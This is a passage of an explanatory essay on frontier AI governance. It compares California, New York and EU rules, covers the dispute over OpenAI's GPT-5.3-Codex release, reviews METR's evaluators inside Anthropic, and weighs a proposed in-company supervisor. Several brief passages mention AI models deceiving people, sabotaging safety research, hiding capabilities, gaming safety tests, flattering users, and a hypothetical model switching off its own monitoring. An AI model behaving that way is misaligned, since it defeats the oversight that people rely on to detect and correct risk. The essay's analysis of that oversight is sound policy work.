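New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

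| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must the company publicly name the person who approves a release? | No | No | No, but it must assign responsibility for risks to particular roles |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
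| Must it report departures from the framework? | No general duty, but it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No general duty, but it must report incidents within 72 hours | It must record departures, with reasons, in an assessment at least once a year |
| Does it protect objectors? | Yes, if their job is to deal with catastrophic risks | Only through the state's general labour law | Yes, through the code and the EU's whistleblower directive |
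| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. In the earlier invented example, a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, even if the state were certain to catch it. If the company had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the largest European fine would be $300 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it would be an expected loss of $30 million, more than the cost of the delay. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but executives can still ignore the Californian fine much more easily, and they may worry more about the publicity than about the fine itself.

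None of the three requires the company to tell the public who approved a release. In its framework for complying with the Californian and European rules, OpenAI lists two of its companies as responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but names no individual. It gives the Irish company's directors oversight of risk. OpenAI also promises a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the framework, but only for the purposes of the European code.

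The most useful rule for detecting overrides is probably in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. If the chief executive rejected the safety staff's advice, the company would find it hard to describe the decision honestly without saying so. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

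### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

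These safeguards protect against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring them for any model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

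OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company first explained it alongside the model it helped, which makes it look much like a rule change made for a launch. The finding on autonomy is also open to question. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for working independently. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it has sometimes been about other dangers it could not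 rule out, the safeguards would have been required under both readings.

The public evidence suggests that nobody overruled the safety staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. If the Midas Project is right, the executives and their reviewers both misread the rule. An exception log would then have been empty, but an outside reader with a copy of the framework was well placed to notice the mistake.

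California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, so the Midas Project cannot take the question to court. Tyler Johnston, its founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose and change its own safety plan, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it.

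That freedom gives a company a reason to promise less. Since May 2026 OpenAI has used its newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, and it describes the older Preparedness Framework as sometimes going beyond what the law requires. Anyone who now accused OpenAI of violating the Preparedness Framework might first have to show that SB 53 covers it. The law's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

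Anthropic has a second, legal document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's recent conduct, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Calvin called this document weaker than the policy and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that faced a fine whenever it missed an ambitious target would probably stop publishing such targets. But outsiders need to know which promises the company must keep.

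### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them with a federal rule or forbidding them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to pre-empt many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and pre-emption by Congress was still a proposal in late October 2026.

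Anthropic made one such proposal. A leaked draft of its bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and Calvin read it as ending states' power to block dangerous deployments. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing no bill, because it would remove so much state law.

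Amodei replied that, when AI regulation was politically unpopular, Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. A single national law would spare companies from following dozens of slightly different state laws, and it could have stronger penalties than California's. But if it pre-empted SB 53 without replacing the whistleblower section, some employees would lose protection they have had only since January.

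### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside experts can examine a company without any legal power over it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has done this for Anthropic several times. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response, so such reviews can have some effect.

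The next major review appeared on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

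Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was unwelcome. But Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the risk as it stood in July. If they had found an unacceptable danger, their warning would have reached the public about three months late, and Anthropic's executives would still have decided how to respond.

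In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

Anthropic started hosting six METR employees on 15 October. It gave them workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto their conclusions, although it could have vetoed the October review.

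The right to redact mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

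Anthropic's reason is fair, since a description of how to speed up AI research could help careless rivals as well as careful ones. So the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, provided METR is more independent than the company's own staff.

A second document published that day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contained a clearer disagreement. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action, so whoever decides whether a model has crossed it has much of the power. METR could publish its doubts but could not make Anthropic act as though the models had crossed the threshold.

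Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that keep accountants independent would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

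Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules do not cover friendships, which are hard to avoid in a field where few people understand the models. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Adding evaluators would help more if they independently checked the same claims than if each examined a different part of the company.

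Even an independent evaluator might struggle to give a clear answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a safety test because training taught it to game the test. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, but METR often has nothing as solid to check Anthropic's claims against, so an executive who dislikes its conclusion can reasonably say that experts disagree.

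### A supervisor who could stop a release

Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that Anthropic's plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor follows a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

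They propose a team with these powers inside each frontier AI company. All the companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

The supervisor could halt only the actions on a short, published list:

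- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing

Suppose the team finds on a Monday that a new model can switch off its own monitoring. The head of safety might have until Wednesday to respond and the board until Friday. If neither fixed the problem, the supervisor could hold the release over the weekend. The chief executive could appeal but could not dismiss the supervisor or quietly launch the model during the hold.

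Outside supervisors based in AI companies' offices would have helped most where executives bypassed or ignored their own staff. The OpenAI employees who asked about monitoring and got an answer about the schedule could have taken their question to one of these supervisors. Supervisors would have helped much less with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was probably far below any threshold for catastrophic risk.

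The plan would initially rest on a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing an order to stop that put years of work at stake could withdraw or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business, and that governments eventually require it by law. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, is a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, it inspected its members and could suspend or expel them.

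A company that signed alone would also accept delays that its competitors could avoid. Under the proposal, the stops on training and release would therefore take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. That is sensible, although it lets each company wait for the others. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. This gives them an interest in promoting decision records, but less obviously in promoting the supervisor.

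### The Swiss supervisor and Credit Suisse

A supervisor can have strong powers and still fail. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. The bank's managers had ignored warnings about its client Archegos, but FINMA had repeatedly taken action. In its review that December, FINMA counted 43 preliminary investigations, nine reprimands, 16 criminal complaints and 14 completed enforcement cases, three of them against individuals.

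Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this that a supervisor must use the powers it has. FINMA never used its strongest power before the crisis, and they argue that a warning has little force if the bank doubts an order will follow.

This seems right, but FINMA had a good reason for its restraint. Withdrawing the licence of one of the world's largest banks could have started the kind of panic that supervisors exist to prevent, and Switzerland might not have been able to bear the damage. FINMA's milder powers were too weak because it could not impose fines, which left it few options between a reprimand that Credit Suisse could tolerate and closing the bank. It later asked for the power to impose fines, and for a rule that would make senior managers personally responsible for particular areas of the bank.

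FINMA had also granted the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. The relief made the parent bank look stronger than it was. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's managers were mainly to blame, but it criticised FINMA for granting the relief. Exceptions made by an outside supervisor therefore need reasons and an expiry date as much as those made by an executive.

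An AI supervisor's threat to use its strongest power would be more believable than a bank supervisor's, because that power would be closer to freezing one of a bank's products than to closing the bank. Holding back a single model for three weeks costs money, but customers can keep using the company's older models. The threat would become less believable if hospitals or banks came to depend on a model already in use, because withdrawing it could then do serious harm.

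Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require the supervisor to record each decision not to act, and someone to review it. FINMA would then have had to explain in writing after each investigation why a reprimand was enough, and the pattern might have been obvious by the tenth explanation.

### When the US government stopped two models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could already stop an AI company from offering its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

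An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any intention to require licences. But OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can overrule a company's chief executive. The company wanted to keep selling, and the government acted without waiting for it to sign a contract. If an executive had released a dangerous model over the safety staff's objections, this power could have corrected the mistake faster than any lawsuit.

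The government's decisions should pass the same four tests as an executive's override. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, a company cannot easily tell what it must do to pass, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike. Some secrecy about the tests themselves is reasonable.

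Secret reasons make suspicion more likely. Anthropic had clashed with the Department of War within the previous year, in a dispute that Amodei lists among the costly stands his company has taken. The two events may have been unrelated, but an official who wanted to punish a company or favour its competitor could use the same power, also without explanation.

Courts offer only limited help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Swiss courts have had more power over FINMA, the country's financial regulator. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds during the bank's rescue, but in October 2025 a court ruled that FINMA had lacked the legal authority to do so. FINMA appealed the ruling.

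Anthropic's leaked bill would have dealt with the problem by restricting the government. Calvin said it seemed to create an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a company's models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it has just had two models withdrawn, but its worries about arbitrary power could still be valid.

A time limit might protect both sides better. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the supervisor they propose should be able to impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. Under the same rule with a 14-day limit, for example, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to persuade a judge or an independent panel to keep the models off the market.
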